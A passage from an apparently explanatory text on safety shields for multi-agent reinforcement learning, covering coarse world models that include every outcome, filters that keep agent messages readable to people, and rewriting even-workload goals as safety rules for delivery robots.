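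| Assured MARL | Total risk stays within a limit | An abstract model with the right connections and probabilities |
| MOISE+MARL with a hardness of 1 | Agents choose only actions that belong to their roles | Rules that cover every situation |

A coarse model can still be safe if it includes every possible outcome. Suppose a robot sometimes slides one cell further on a wet floor. If the model leaves this out, the shield lets another robot stop directly in front of it. If the model includes sliding as a possibility, the shield keeps an extra cell free even when the floor is dry, which slows the robots' work.

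### Readable messages and even workloads

A filter can restrict which symbols agents send, but whether people understand them depends on what they mean. Kottur and colleagues found that agents with limited vocabularies could still use symbols whose meaning changed with the question and the round. Designers could define a dictionary and permit the symbol for "corridor blocked" only when the corridor is blocked. This is a rule on states and actions, but the designers have to invent the language themselves. *VACS* (2026) uses similar checks in shields for agents that exchange messages. Each shield relies on messages satisfying conditions that the designers declared in advance. A message could satisfy all these conditions and still be unclear to a person.

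Requiring an even workload over time has the same problem as requiring that something "eventually" happens, because later work can always correct an uneven start. Designers can turn it into a safety rule, such as one that no robot ever gets more than two deliveries ahead of any other. The shield then has to stop a robot that is two ahead from making another delivery, even if it is right beside the next item. If one robot breaks down after ten deliveries, the others have to stop at twelve.
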